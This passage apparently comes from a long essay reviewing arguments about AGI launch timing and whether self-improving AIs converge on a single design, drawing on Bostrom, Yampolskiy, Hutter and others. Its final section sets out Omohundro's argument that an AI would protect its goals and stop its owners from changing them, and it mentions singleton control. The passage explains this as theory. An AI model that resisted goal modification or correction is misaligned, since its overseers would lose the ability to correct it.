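Bostrom agrees that if medicine could defeat ageing without superintelligence, people could live long enough to wait for a safer launch. In his example, if age-related decline slowed by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years to launch AGI might be justified, and fewer people would die during that wait than during a ten-year wait today. He also models a case in which mortality falls to its post-launch level as soon as AGI becomes possible. That fall lengthens the best pause somewhat at a 3% discount rate and sometimes greatly at 1.5%.

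He never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he treats many other uncertainties in detail. When critics raised this, he answered that progress against ageing had been slow so far, and that help from weaker AI would be another reason to pause as late as possible.

The slow progress doesn't clearly favour his side. If it is mostly due to waiting for trials, a superintelligence would face much of the same delay. If it is due to a shortage of ideas, AI well short of superintelligence might supply many of them. The case for accepting a large risk is strongest if ageing is too hard for people and weaker AI to solve but fairly easy for a superintelligence, and nobody has good evidence that this is true.

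### What people want besides more years

Many people want their children to outlive them and don't want humanity to end. Bostrom replies that grandparents may accept a delay in AI for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want a faster cure for their grandparents, so he expects these effects to roughly cancel out.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this still covers only people alive now. He thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey to support this guess, and Bostrom has no survey of that question either.

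Häggström was also alarmed that some of the models favor an immediate launch at a 95% risk. In the basic timing model, this happens only if safety work cuts the risk by less than about 0.06% a year, so that waiting achieves almost nothing. He objects more broadly that Bostrom can disown reckless conclusions as consequences of an assumption while readers treat them as advice. Some of the press coverage supports him. Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026) said that, by the paper's logic, developing superintelligence would be mathematically justifiable even if it destroyed humanity in 96 cases out of 100.

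Häggström thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A majority could refuse a gamble that many old or dying people would gladly take, so a vote wouldn't remove the conflict between the two groups. But it would let people weigh the survival of their families and of humanity against their own extra years, instead of leaving a few developers to choose for them.

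## The case that self-improving AIs would reach the same design

The other major prediction about advanced AI is that self-improving systems would all settle into one best form. Moravec expected competition to bring this about but didn't describe the form. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, described it in 2015, in what remains the most explicit statement of the claim. His argument is about design and borrows from a mathematical theory in which intelligence has a maximum.

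### Yampolskiy's convergence theory

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguished recursive self-improvement from ordinary tuning. Software that adjusts its own settings gets better at its task. A recursively self-improving system also gets better at making improvements, and it might replace most of its code many times over. He called the program that starts the process the seed AI. He knew of no working example and wrote that such systems had not been proven possible. AI companies have since begun to pursue recursive self-improvement, but Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that people still lack clear frameworks for thinking about where it would lead.

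Yampolskiy's answer takes up only three paragraphs of his paper. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Intelligence has an upper limit.
2. Self-improving systems that are trying to become superintelligent all reach the limit in the end, probably by different routes.
3. They can't become more intelligent after that, but they can become faster, so each tries to make its code smaller.
4. Each eventually discovers the shortest program that has the maximum level of ability.
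5. This program is the same for all of them. It would be a practical relative of AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that acts optimally given unlimited computation.

He added that a clever enough system might deduce the final program directly from basic physics and the theory of program length.

If every step of the argument held, the AIs would reach a final form in the strict sense, because any change to their shared program would make it longer or less capable.

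Yampolskiy titles this part of the paper "RSI Convergence Theorem" (for recursive self-improvement), but in the text he calls the idea a hypothesis and an intuition, and he supports it with a thought experiment rather than a proof. The argument doesn't use the formal definitions of self-improvement that the paper reviews.

He wrote that the outcome would be the same "in all cases" and then named three cases in which it might not be:

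- Intelligence may have no upper limit. Some people define it as the ability to find patterns, and a pattern can always involve one more variable.
- Several programs may have the maximum ability and be equally short.
- The systems may be specialised for different environments instead of being generally intelligent.

He also thought self-improving systems probably have stable resting points below human intelligence as well as above it, so some might stop improving long before reaching the maximum.

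After these concessions, the claim is that if intelligence has a maximum, if exactly one shortest program reaches it, and if general-purpose systems keep improving until they find that program, they will all run the same program. This is nearly true by definition, so the case depends on how plausible each condition is.

### A scale of intelligence with a top

The idea that intelligence has a maximum comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one, proposing that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

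An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to them. After each action, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number showing how well it is doing. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess 1, which wins half the time and earns an average of 50 cents a round. But if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds. An intelligent agent would notice the bias and switch to guessing 2, earning an average of 81 cents a round.

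Legg and Hutter's measure adds up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E.

- π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its intelligence.
- μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward is limited.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
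- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* explains that infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones, in the spirit of Occam's razor.

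Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, so that their weights were 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simple one and 0.2 in the complex one would score 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119. An agent that earned 0.5 in the simple one and 1 in the complex one would score about 0.094. The first agent would count as more intelligent, even though the second earned the maximum reward in the complex environment.

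The universal intelligence measure is only a theoretical definition and can't test real agents directly, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out. It also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, because program lengths differ between languages. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) examines this dependence.

AIXI, which Hutter had defined several years earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts with every program that might be generating its environment and rules out those that conflict with what it has observed. It gives each remaining program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Then it takes the action with the highest weighted average reward across these programs and repeats the process with the new observation.

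No agent can beat AIXI on this measure. An agent's score is the reward it could expect in an environment picked at random, with the formula's weights making simple environments more likely, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises expected reward under those same weights. The score has an upper limit because the rewards do. A measure without an upper limit, such as the length of the longest proof an agent could find, might have no best agent.

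AIXI can't run on any real computer, since it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. In *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) used a ranking of problems that no computer can solve to analyse how far AIXI is from being computable. Hutter had proposed a computable substitute, AIXItl, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It outperforms any other agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per decision, but its computing time is proportional to t × 2^l. With a limit of 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, that is about 10³⁰ times t. Yampolskiy's final program would have to be far more efficient than AIXItl, and he didn't say how it would work.

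The theory still has prominent supporters. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe "Universal AI" as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence, but they don't predict that real systems will reach it. If AI research starts to speed itself up, they expect frictions to eventually slow the growth into an S-shaped curve, though they say nobody knows when. Real systems could therefore stop improving far below the theoretical maximum.

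### Tic-tac-toe and chess

If intelligence is a score between 0 and 1, an intelligence explosion seems impossible. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) examined this problem by imagining worlds that contained only a game.

In a world of tic-tac-toe, an agent can learn never to lose, and after that, more intelligence would not help it. Faster computers would let it play more games per second, but not better.

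Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to examine every possible continuation to the end of the game and choose the best. This would take far too much computing, so players can keep getting closer to perfection without reaching it. Hutter thought the universe might contain just enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

He then showed how a change of scale can make bounded progress look explosive. Suppose a chess program's intelligence I rises steadily towards 1, the level of perfect play. Measured as 1/(1 − I), the same progress goes to infinity:

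| Intelligence (I) | Rescaled as 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | infinite |

Changing the scale used to score a program doesn't change how well it plays. Hutter found the original scale more plausible than one that rates a program at 0.999 ten times higher than one at 0.99, because the first program plays only slightly better. A graph that shoots upwards is therefore weak evidence that intelligence is unbounded, since its shape depends on the units.

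Small differences near the top might still matter a lot. Hutter compared them to the split seconds that decide a winner-take-all race, though he admitted the analogy was weak. He also doubted that humans are already close to the maximum but couldn't rule it out.

The games are better evidence for a maximum than for a single best design. Hutter mentions in passing that tic-tac-toe has many optimal strategies. One perfect player might always open in the centre and another in a corner, and neither would ever lose. Reaching the maximum score would stop both from improving without making them alike. The real world is also much richer than chess, and Hutter thought intelligence in it might have no upper limit, though he found it hard to argue rigorously either way.

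### The most that matter can compute

Yampolskiy also based the upper limit on physics. Every AI needs hardware, and he cited work by Hans Bremermann, Seth Lloyd and others on how much any computer can do, but he didn't give their figures.

Lloyd's best-known calculation, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, is for a computer that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. It uses a theorem that Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, later applied to the whole cosmos. A physical system needs energy to change from one distinguishable state to another, and with energy E it can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is a constant of quantum physics, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The calculation has two steps:

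1. By Einstein's formula E = mc², one kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules.
2. The limit is therefore 2 × 9 × 10¹⁶ divided by (3.14 × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴), or about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Such a machine could store about 10³¹ bits. It would have to turn all its mass into energy for computing, which would heat it to about a billion degrees. A later analysis, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, argues that gravity lowers the maximum speed a thousandfold for a computer that does many things at once, and a billionfold for one that works step by step.

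A current AI chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. Genewein and colleagues report that better hardware has multiplied the computing power a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year for six decades. If the speed of a one-kilogram computer grew at that rate, it would take about 200 years to reach Lloyd's limit. Yampolskiy accepted that such limits are probably very far away, and that a system that stopped at them would still look superintelligent to us.

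Finite memory supports his first step better than AIXI does. A computer that stores n bits has at most 2ⁿ possible programs of that length. Because that number is finite, at least one program must have the highest score under any measure of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's.

But the argument applies to one machine at a time. A two-kilogram computer can hold programs that a one-kilogram computer can't, and Yampolskiy himself wrote that an AI could keep gathering matter at up to the speed of light. The limit would keep rising as long as the AI grew. Different machines might also have different best programs. A chess program for a phone has to be selective about which moves it examines, while one for a supercomputer can examine many more.

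Finding the best program by trying them all would be impractical even at Lloyd's limit. A one-kilogram computer running at that limit since the Big Bang would have performed about 2 × 10⁶⁸ operations. That would be only enough for AIXItl to make one decision using programs of up to about 227 bits, or 28 characters of text, if each program ran for one step.

### A compiler that improves itself

Even if a maximum exists, self-improving systems might not reach it. To show how the process might stop, Yampolskiy used an example from *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen. An optimising compiler is a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, and programmers can also run it on its own code. The first pass might make the compiler 20% faster and the second another 3%. After a few more passes, it would make no further changes.

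The percentages are illustrative, not measured. If each gain were 15% of the one before, as the drop from 20% to 3% suggests, repeating the process would never make the compiler more than about 24% faster in total.

The gains run out because the compiler gets faster but uses the same techniques to improve code each time. Once it has applied them all to itself, further passes change nothing, a state mathematicians call a fixed point. A recursively self-improving AI is supposed to discover new techniques. Yampolskiy's *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* therefore classifies the compiler as ordinary self-improvement, so it is only an analogy for what a recursively self-improving AI would do.

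The compiler analogy also illustrates stability, not convergence. Two compilers with different optimizations would both stop changing, but at different points. Someone would have to give each the other's optimizations to make them alike.

Some mathematical results suggest that more capable systems would also run out of improvements if they worked entirely alone. Yampolskiy described a proof by Matt Mahoney about programs that write their own successors. Anyone with the first program and the number n can recreate the nth program by running the process n times, so the nth program contains little more information than the first program and n together. A million generations add only about 20 bits. This doesn't limit ability as tightly, because a small amount of information can determine very skilled behavior, just as the one-page rules of chess determine perfect play.

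*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, separates the claim that a system improves itself recursively from the claim that it can do so without limit. One result it covers is that language models that train on their own output can't keep improving forever unless they receive a steady supply of new information from outside or acquire a way to build symbolic models, which present systems lack.

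These results make it more plausible that a self-contained AI would eventually level off, but they weaken the case that all AIs would level off at the same point. If progress depends on outside information, two systems with access to different data and experiments could stop at different points. Heylighen went further, arguing from the same dependence that superhuman intelligence could not arise in a closed system at all. He expected it to emerge from a network of people, computers and other technologies.

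Yampolskiy also lists many reasons why self-improvement might fail before it reached any maximum. Nobody knows how to test a system more intelligent than the tester, and an AI would need such tests to choose its successors. A change that helped it at chess might hurt it at poker. Small bugs, harmless at first, could build up over many generations until the system broke down. He raised these problems to question whether recursive self-improvement is possible, but in arguing for convergence he assumes that every system overcomes them.

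### From equal ability to identical code

Even if many AIs reached the same maximum ability, their programs might still be very different. Yampolskiy therefore needed another reason to expect the programs to become alike, and he proposed that each AI would shrink its code to run faster.

This is the weakest step, because shorter programs are often slower. A programmer could write a perfect chess program in a few pages of code that examines every continuation to the end of the game, but the program would not choose its first move within the lifetime of the Sun. Strong chess programs are much longer because they include knowledge that saves them from examining most positions. Similarly, a compressed file takes up less space, but the computer has to unpack it before using it. An AI redesigning itself to run faster would often have a reason to make its code longer.

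The AIs also couldn't be sure when to stop shortening their programs. No general method can prove that a program is the shortest one that does its job, because that would require ruling out every shorter program, including some that run for an extremely long time before it is clear whether they work. Two systems could therefore settle on different short programs without knowing whether a shorter one existed.

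The exception for equally short programs matters little if the differences between them are trivial. Swapping two instructions that don't affect each other gives a different program of the same length, but not a different kind of mind. The exception would matter if two equally short programs stored knowledge or made plans in quite different ways, which Yampolskiy's argument doesn't rule out.

A more defensible version of the argument would replace the shortest program with the best compromise between speed, memory and ability. AIs that used the same hardware and faced the same tasks would then tend to become more alike, as aircraft do when their designers work with the same air and fuels. This convergence would last only while the hardware and tasks stayed the same, and there could be exceptions.

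### One agent in many places

Yampolskiy thought that convergence implied what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agent in control of everything. *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, a conference version of the argument, adds that goals would converge too, because nearly every AI would want to preserve itself and gather resources. But two AIs that both want resources may want the same ones, so sharing these goals could lead to conflict as easily as to unity.

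He also suggested that AIs in distant parts of the universe could cooperate without exchanging signals, which philosophers call acausal cooperation. Each would realise that the others had the same architecture and could predict their behaviour by simulating it exactly. If two identical programs face identical choices, each can be sure that the other will choose as it does, so each can safely cooperate. But this requires the choices to be identical as well as the programs. AIs near different stars would have different memories and face different problems, and one could not simulate another exactly without knowing what the other had observed.

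Finally, Yampolskiy speculated that humanity is slowly heading towards the same point in the space of possible minds, and that people could discover their "ultimate destiny" and their purpose in life by studying an AI that had already reached that point. Even if his theory were correct for software, the claim about humanity would need a separate argument. People don't rewrite their own brains to find the shortest program, and evolution has selected them for leaving descendants, not for reaching the highest possible intelligence. Even if humanity did become such a mind, that wouldn't show that people ought to want it.

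## Reasons to doubt that there is one best design

Yampolskiy assumes that a single best program exists and that self-improving AIs could find it. Several mathematical results count against one assumption or the other. Some are weaker objections than they first appear, because they cover every logically possible problem, including many that no real AI would face.

### Best at what

Which of two agents is better overall can depend on how much someone decides each task matters. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 on one task and 0.5 on another, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the tasks have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A's total is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.78, and B's is 0.62. Swapping the weights reverses the order.

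*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) gives a more realistic case. One AI solves ten out of ten moderately difficult problems, while another solves nine out of ten harder problems and fails badly on the last. Their average performance is about the same, but the reliable one would make a better driver and the other a better scientist. Turchin also expects an AI to improve the abilities that serve its own goals, so AIs with different goals would weight abilities differently. They might still develop many of the same skills, since engineering and persuasion could help with almost any goal.

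An agent that scored 0.9 on both tasks would beat A and B whatever the weights. If one design were at least as good as every other in all environments, nobody would need to argue about weights. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such design exists if all computable environments count. If two agents behave differently, then at the first point where they choose different actions, some environment will give the first agent the maximum reward forever and the second nothing, and another environment will do the reverse. Neither agent is therefore at least as good as the other in every environment.

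The ranking of designs depends on how much weight each environment gets. Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and a program's length depends on the reference machine, meaning the computer or programming language that runs it.

For an ideal predictor, the choice of machine hardly matters. Any general-purpose machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine adds at most a constant to the length of each program and causes only a limited number of extra wrong predictions. The predictor receives the next item in the sequence whatever it predicted, so it soon corrects its mistakes.

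An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and a false belief about an action it never tries can last forever. Leike and Hutter used this to build what they called a dogmatic prior, a set of starting beliefs that holds AIXI to almost any fixed way of behaving:

1. Choose any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing.
2. Define a "hell" environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives it zero reward forever once it does anything else.
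3. Choose a reference machine on which the hell environment has a very short program. AIXI then starts out giving it a weight of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number, and gives all its ordinary beliefs together the remaining ε/(1 + ε).
4. As long as AIXI follows the policy, both sets of beliefs predict the same observations, so no evidence ever changes the weights.
5. Rewards can't exceed 1, so AIXI expects at most ε/(1 + ε) from doing anything else. It keeps to the policy whenever it expects more than ε from it.

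With ε = 0.01, AIXI would keep doing nothing as long as it expected more than 1% of the maximum reward. Such an AIXI can score almost as low as any agent can when a more ordinary reference machine is used to measure it. With a suitable reference machine, any computable policy, including doing nothing, can also come arbitrarily close to the top score.

The problem also affects AIXItl, the computable substitute for AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

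Nobody has found a principled rule for excluding machines like these, even though they are obviously contrived. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to pick out natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, which failed because the calculation has no stable answer. Another rule would accept only machines that need short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard. This rule would also give little protection, because with ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

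A better remedy is to make the agent explore. One modified agent tries unfamiliar actions often enough that its average performance approaches the optimum in any computable environment, whichever reference machine it started with. Leike and Hutter warn that it has to take actions it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. It can also reach the optimum by falling into a trap where nothing it does makes any difference, so any behaviour counts as optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions a related remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, and acts for a while as if it were true.

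These results show that the target in Yampolskiy's argument is not unique. There is a different AIXI for each reference machine, and the theory doesn't determine which one a practical AI should imitate. The results don't show that real AIs would differ much. AIs that could test their beliefs easily and safely would probably come to agree on most of what they could test. Their starting assumptions would matter most for decisions they couldn't try out first, such as whether to do something irreversible.

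### No free lunch

The "No Free Lunch" theorems are often cited as proof that no general-purpose method can be best. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied algorithms that search a finite set of candidates for one with a good score. Their main theorem is that, for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over all possible problems f.

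Here m is the number of different candidates tried and d is the list of scores found. When all problems count equally, any given list of scores is as likely with one algorithm as with the other, so their average performance is the same. An algorithm that always moves towards better scores does no better on average than one that moves towards worse scores or picks at random.

For example, a player may open two of three boxes, each of which either contains a prize or is empty. There are eight possible arrangements, and the player finds at least one prize in six of them, because the two chosen boxes are both empty in the other two. This is true whichever boxes the player opens, even if the second choice depends on the first result. When all eight arrangements are equally likely, the player can't learn anything about the other boxes by opening one.

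If the left-hand box held a prize nine times out of ten, it would make sense to open it first. In a similar theorem about learning from examples, any learner gets 50% of new cases right, averaged over every possible way of sorting things into two classes. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) traces the problem with such results to the assumption that all these ways are equally likely, since the training examples then provide no evidence about the new ones.

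Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) set out to show how far the real world is from that assumption in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Almost all random data cannot be compressed. The chance that a random string of bits can be described in at least 21 fewer bits is at most about one in a million. Real data usually compress well because they contain patterns, and the researchers found that very different kinds of data share a tendency towards simple patterns.

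In one experiment, researchers rearranged tables of data on subjects such as clicks and airline delays into images with no meaningful visual structure, then trained neural networks designed for computer vision on them. The networks still learned to predict the answers, and a mathematical guarantee based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy on new cases. In another test, the language model GPT-3 strongly favoured number sequences that simple formulas could generate, and even untrained language models somewhat favoured simpler ones.

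The theorems still feature in arguments about AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses them to argue against definitions of AGI that claim true generality. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that any claim to learn generally assumes a particular distribution of tasks, stated or not. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports a dispute between LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns, but he thought LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

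That distinction leaves most of the convergence claim intact. Yampolskiy only needs a program that is best in our world, not in every logically possible one. The theorems show that we can't prove such a program exists without assuming something about the world. The work of Goldblum and colleagues suggests that a preference for simple patterns is a useful assumption almost everywhere, but many different programs could have that preference.

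### Functions with no fastest program

Wolpert and Macready counted how many candidates an algorithm tries but left out its running time. Running time is central to Yampolskiy's argument because he expects AIs that have reached maximum intelligence to keep making themselves faster until they find the best program. But the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some functions have no fastest program.

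One version of Blum's speed-up theorem describes a function whose output is always yes or no. For any program that computes it, another program takes at most the logarithm of the first one's running time on all sufficiently large inputs. If the first takes a million steps on such an input, the second takes at most about 20. A third program takes only about 4, although its advantage may begin only at still larger inputs, and there is always a faster program after that.

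Blum constructed the function from a list of all programs. For each input, the function's value is chosen to be the opposite of the answer given by a program on the list that answers too quickly, so every program that is too quick is wrong somewhere. Anyone computing the function has to check which programs are too quick, and the programs near the top of the list take the longest to check. But each program needs ruling out only once, so a faster version can store the results for the first ten programs in a table and skip those checks. A still faster version can store the results for the first hundred, and so on. The theorem guarantees that the right tables exist, but no general method can work out what they contain.

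Blum's speed-up theorem is weak evidence against a best AI. Blum's function is artificial, and the speed-up may start only with inputs too large to fit in the universe. A real AI would meet finitely many inputs, and for a finite set some program must be the fastest on average. The theorem does show that some problems have no fastest program.

Hutter published a result in 2002 that favours the other side. He described one algorithm that can solve any well-defined problem almost as fast as any program that provably solves it. The algorithm divides its time between three jobs:

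- It searches through all possible proofs for ones showing that some other program gives the correct answers within a stated time limit.
- It works out which of the programs found so far has the lowest limit for the input in question.
- It runs that program, and switches when it finds a better one.

The algorithm's running time is at most about five times the best provable limit, plus the time needed to find the proofs and compare the limits. It avoids Blum's theorem by ignoring programs with no proof of correctness. It is also short, since it needs only a description of the problem and a fixed search procedure. So in theory, a short program can be nearly as fast as a much longer one, which is the kind of result Yampolskiy's argument depends on.

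The difficulty is the amount of computation the search requires. Finding a proof 1,000 bits long, roughly two lines of text, could require checking about 2^1000 candidates, or 10³⁰¹, far more than a one-kilogram computer at Lloyd's physical limit could have checked since the Big Bang. This computation doesn't grow with the size of the input, so mathematicians can ignore it when they consider ever larger inputs, but anyone who wants an answer still has to do the search. A practical AI would need specialised programs that someone had already found, and Hutter's result doesn't imply that different AIs would choose the same ones. Many designs could also fall within the factor of five.

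### Getting stuck on the way

Even if a best design exists, an AI that improves itself in small steps may never reach it. Suppose an AI has a planning system and a memory system, and a new version of each is available:

| Planner | Memory | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 50 |
| New | Old | 40 |
| Old | New | 45 |
| New | New | 90 |

The new versions of the two parts work well only together, so replacing either one alone makes the AI worse. An AI that rejected every change that lowered its score would stay at a local optimum, with a score of 50. Yampolskiy recognised that local optima could make it impossible to guarantee that a self-improving AI's intelligence never falls, even temporarily.

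The AI could try changing both parts together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. An AI with 100 parts and one alternative for each has 4,950 pairs of changes to test, 161,700 sets of three, and about 10³⁰ possible designs. It would need some insight into which changes belong together, and two AIs with different insights could end up with different designs.

Testing would also introduce luck. Turchin cites a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games. In his example, the new version wins 5,050 games and loses 4,950, which is still weak evidence. If there were no draws, a version with no advantage would do at least that well about one time in six. Meeting the usual statistical standard would take nearly 40,000 games. With fewer tests, an AI would sometimes keep a useless change or reject a good one, so two identical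 copies could gradually become different.

The AI's situation would also affect how boldly it changed itself. Turchin distinguishes gradual improvement from radical redesign, which offers larger gains but could make the AI crash. To avoid rewriting the code it is running, an AI could build its successor on another computer. It would then have to make sure that the successor shared its goals and would let itself be switched off if it didn't. If the AI reasons by formal proof, Löb's theorem also limits what it can prove about a successor that reasons the same way. Turchin expects an AI under pressure from rivals to take these risks and an established one to avoid them.

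The designers might also forbid some changes. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that starts from a small amount of code and extends itself as it gains experience. It learned to hold a simple conversation by watching people. The researchers prevented it from ever rewriting the part that manages its motivations, and they expected it to do its best with limited knowledge rather than behave optimally. Such a system can respond differently to the same situation depending on its past experience.

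These obstacles weaken Yampolskiy's claim that all self-improving systems eventually reach the maximum. The obstacles matter less if AIs can learn from one another, because an AI stuck at 50 could copy a rival that had reached 90, or the rival could replace it. The AIs would then become more alike because one design had spread, as phones do when their makers copy each other, but that design might not be the best possible one.

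### What a program can learn alone

An AI with no contact with the outside world faces a stricter limit, the bound that Yampolskiy took from Mahoney's work on programs that write their own successors. If K(P) is the length of the shortest description of program P, the bound is

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + O(log n),

where P₁ is the first program, Pₙ is the nth, and O(log n) is roughly the space needed to write down the number n, about log₂ n bits.

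If the first program contains a million bits of information and the best design contains two million, the AI working alone would need roughly 2^1,000,000 generations to reach it. A best design with a very short description wouldn't have this problem. AIXI's definition, for example, fits on a page, so even a small program could contain enough information to specify it.

Under this bound, isolated AIs could therefore all arrive at the same simple method of learning, but they could all arrive at the same large store of knowledge about chemistry or human behaviour only if they already had it or could derive it from what they had.

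Mahoney counts a program as recursively self-improving only if it produces an endless series of improvements towards a goal that has no maximum, so an AI that reached Yampolskiy's final design and stopped would not qualify.

### The range of possible minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed in 1984 that researchers should map "the structure of the space of possible minds". He expected to find many discontinuities in that space, rather than either a single line dividing things with minds from things without them or differences only of degree. He wanted researchers to compare what different systems could do and then explain the differences by how the systems worked.

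Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, took up this project a year before he published his convergence theory. He treated every mind as a program and gave two simple proofs that the number of possible minds is infinite. One takes a mind with a favourite number and copies it endlessly, giving each copy a different favourite. The other makes variants of a mind that pause after each step of thinking, for one nanosecond in the first variant, two in the second and so on. He concluded that all human minds, about 100 billion so far, occupy a tiny part of the range of possible minds.

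This doesn't show that advanced AIs would stay different. Many possible starting designs could still lead to one endpoint, just as marbles released all over a large bowl end up at the bottom. The two proofs also describe very different kinds of variety. Yampolskiy notes that faster minds would dominate slower ones in the same environment, so competition would tend to remove the delays. It would not tend to remove a favourite number, because that doesn't affect performance. Differences of this second kind could last indefinitely, and some might matter a great deal to people.

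Yampolskiy also argued that two minds with identical designs are different minds if they know different things, just as identical twins are different people. Copies would start to diverge as soon as they had different experiences. So even if all minds converged on one design, there would still be many of them, though they might be much more alike than people are.

### What could still converge

The case for convergence is stronger for parts of an AI than for the whole. Someone looking up a name in a sorted list of a million can check the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat. This takes at most 20 comparisons, and no method that relies only on comparing names can guarantee fewer. The task is narrow enough to have a provable optimum, and any AI that often searched sorted lists would have a good reason to use this method or an equivalent one.

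General learning methods may also recur, though there is no proof that they are the best. Goldblum and colleagues point out that researchers once built separate systems for images, speech and text, and now use transformers, a type of neural network, for all three. Other researchers have begun to measure how similar such models become internally. Goldblum's team also argues that one program could contain many specialised methods, test each on examples it had set aside, and keep whichever worked best. In their experiments, choosing among many models this way reduced accuracy only slightly.

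AIs with different tasks could begin with the same collection of methods, which makes specialisation less of an obstacle to convergence. They would still select different methods and fill them with different knowledge. Turchin expects AIs of similar general ability to have different strengths, which would give them reasons to trade and to check one another's work.

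## Whether goals and power would settle for good

The future could settle into a stable form even if AIs never converged on one design. An AI can rewrite all its code and still pursue its original goal, much as a company can replace its staff, offices and products and still earn money for the same family. For a whole civilisation to settle this way, its goals would have to last, and someone would need enough power to keep enforcing them.

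### Why an agent would protect its goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the standard argument for lasting goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, concluded that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from modification. The reasoning has four steps:

1. An agent chooses between actions by predicting their results and rating those results by its present goal.
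2. Changing its own goal is one of the actions it can consider.
3. With a different goal, it would do different things later, and these would usually do less for the present goal.
4. The change therefore gets a low rating, so the agent avoids it and tries to stop anyone else from making it.

An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi has a reason to keep that goal. If it keeps the goal, it expects to calculate a trillion digits next year. If its owners give it the goal of making paper clips instead, it will calculate none. The AI still rates outcomes by digits, so the paper clips count for nothing. It has this reason even if it doesn't fear change or like itself as it is.

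In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) restricted the argument to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent would often change its intermediate goals as it learned more. Bostrom thought software would have more reason to protect its final goals than itself, since a program that can copy itself, swap memories and redesign its personality doesn't need any particular body or character to achieve those goals. Its final goals could therefore stay the same while its design kept changing.

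Bostrom and Omohundro both listed exceptions. Omohundro summarised his in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute lecture on his paper. The main ones on the two lists are:

- An agent may gain by committing itself. If it comes to value keeping its word, and can show this, others will make deals with it that they would otherwise refuse. Similarly, an agent that values revenge for its own sake can deter attackers.
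- Other agents may care what its goals are, and reward or punish it accordingly.
- It may have goals about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of a goal may cost more to store than it is ever likely to be worth.

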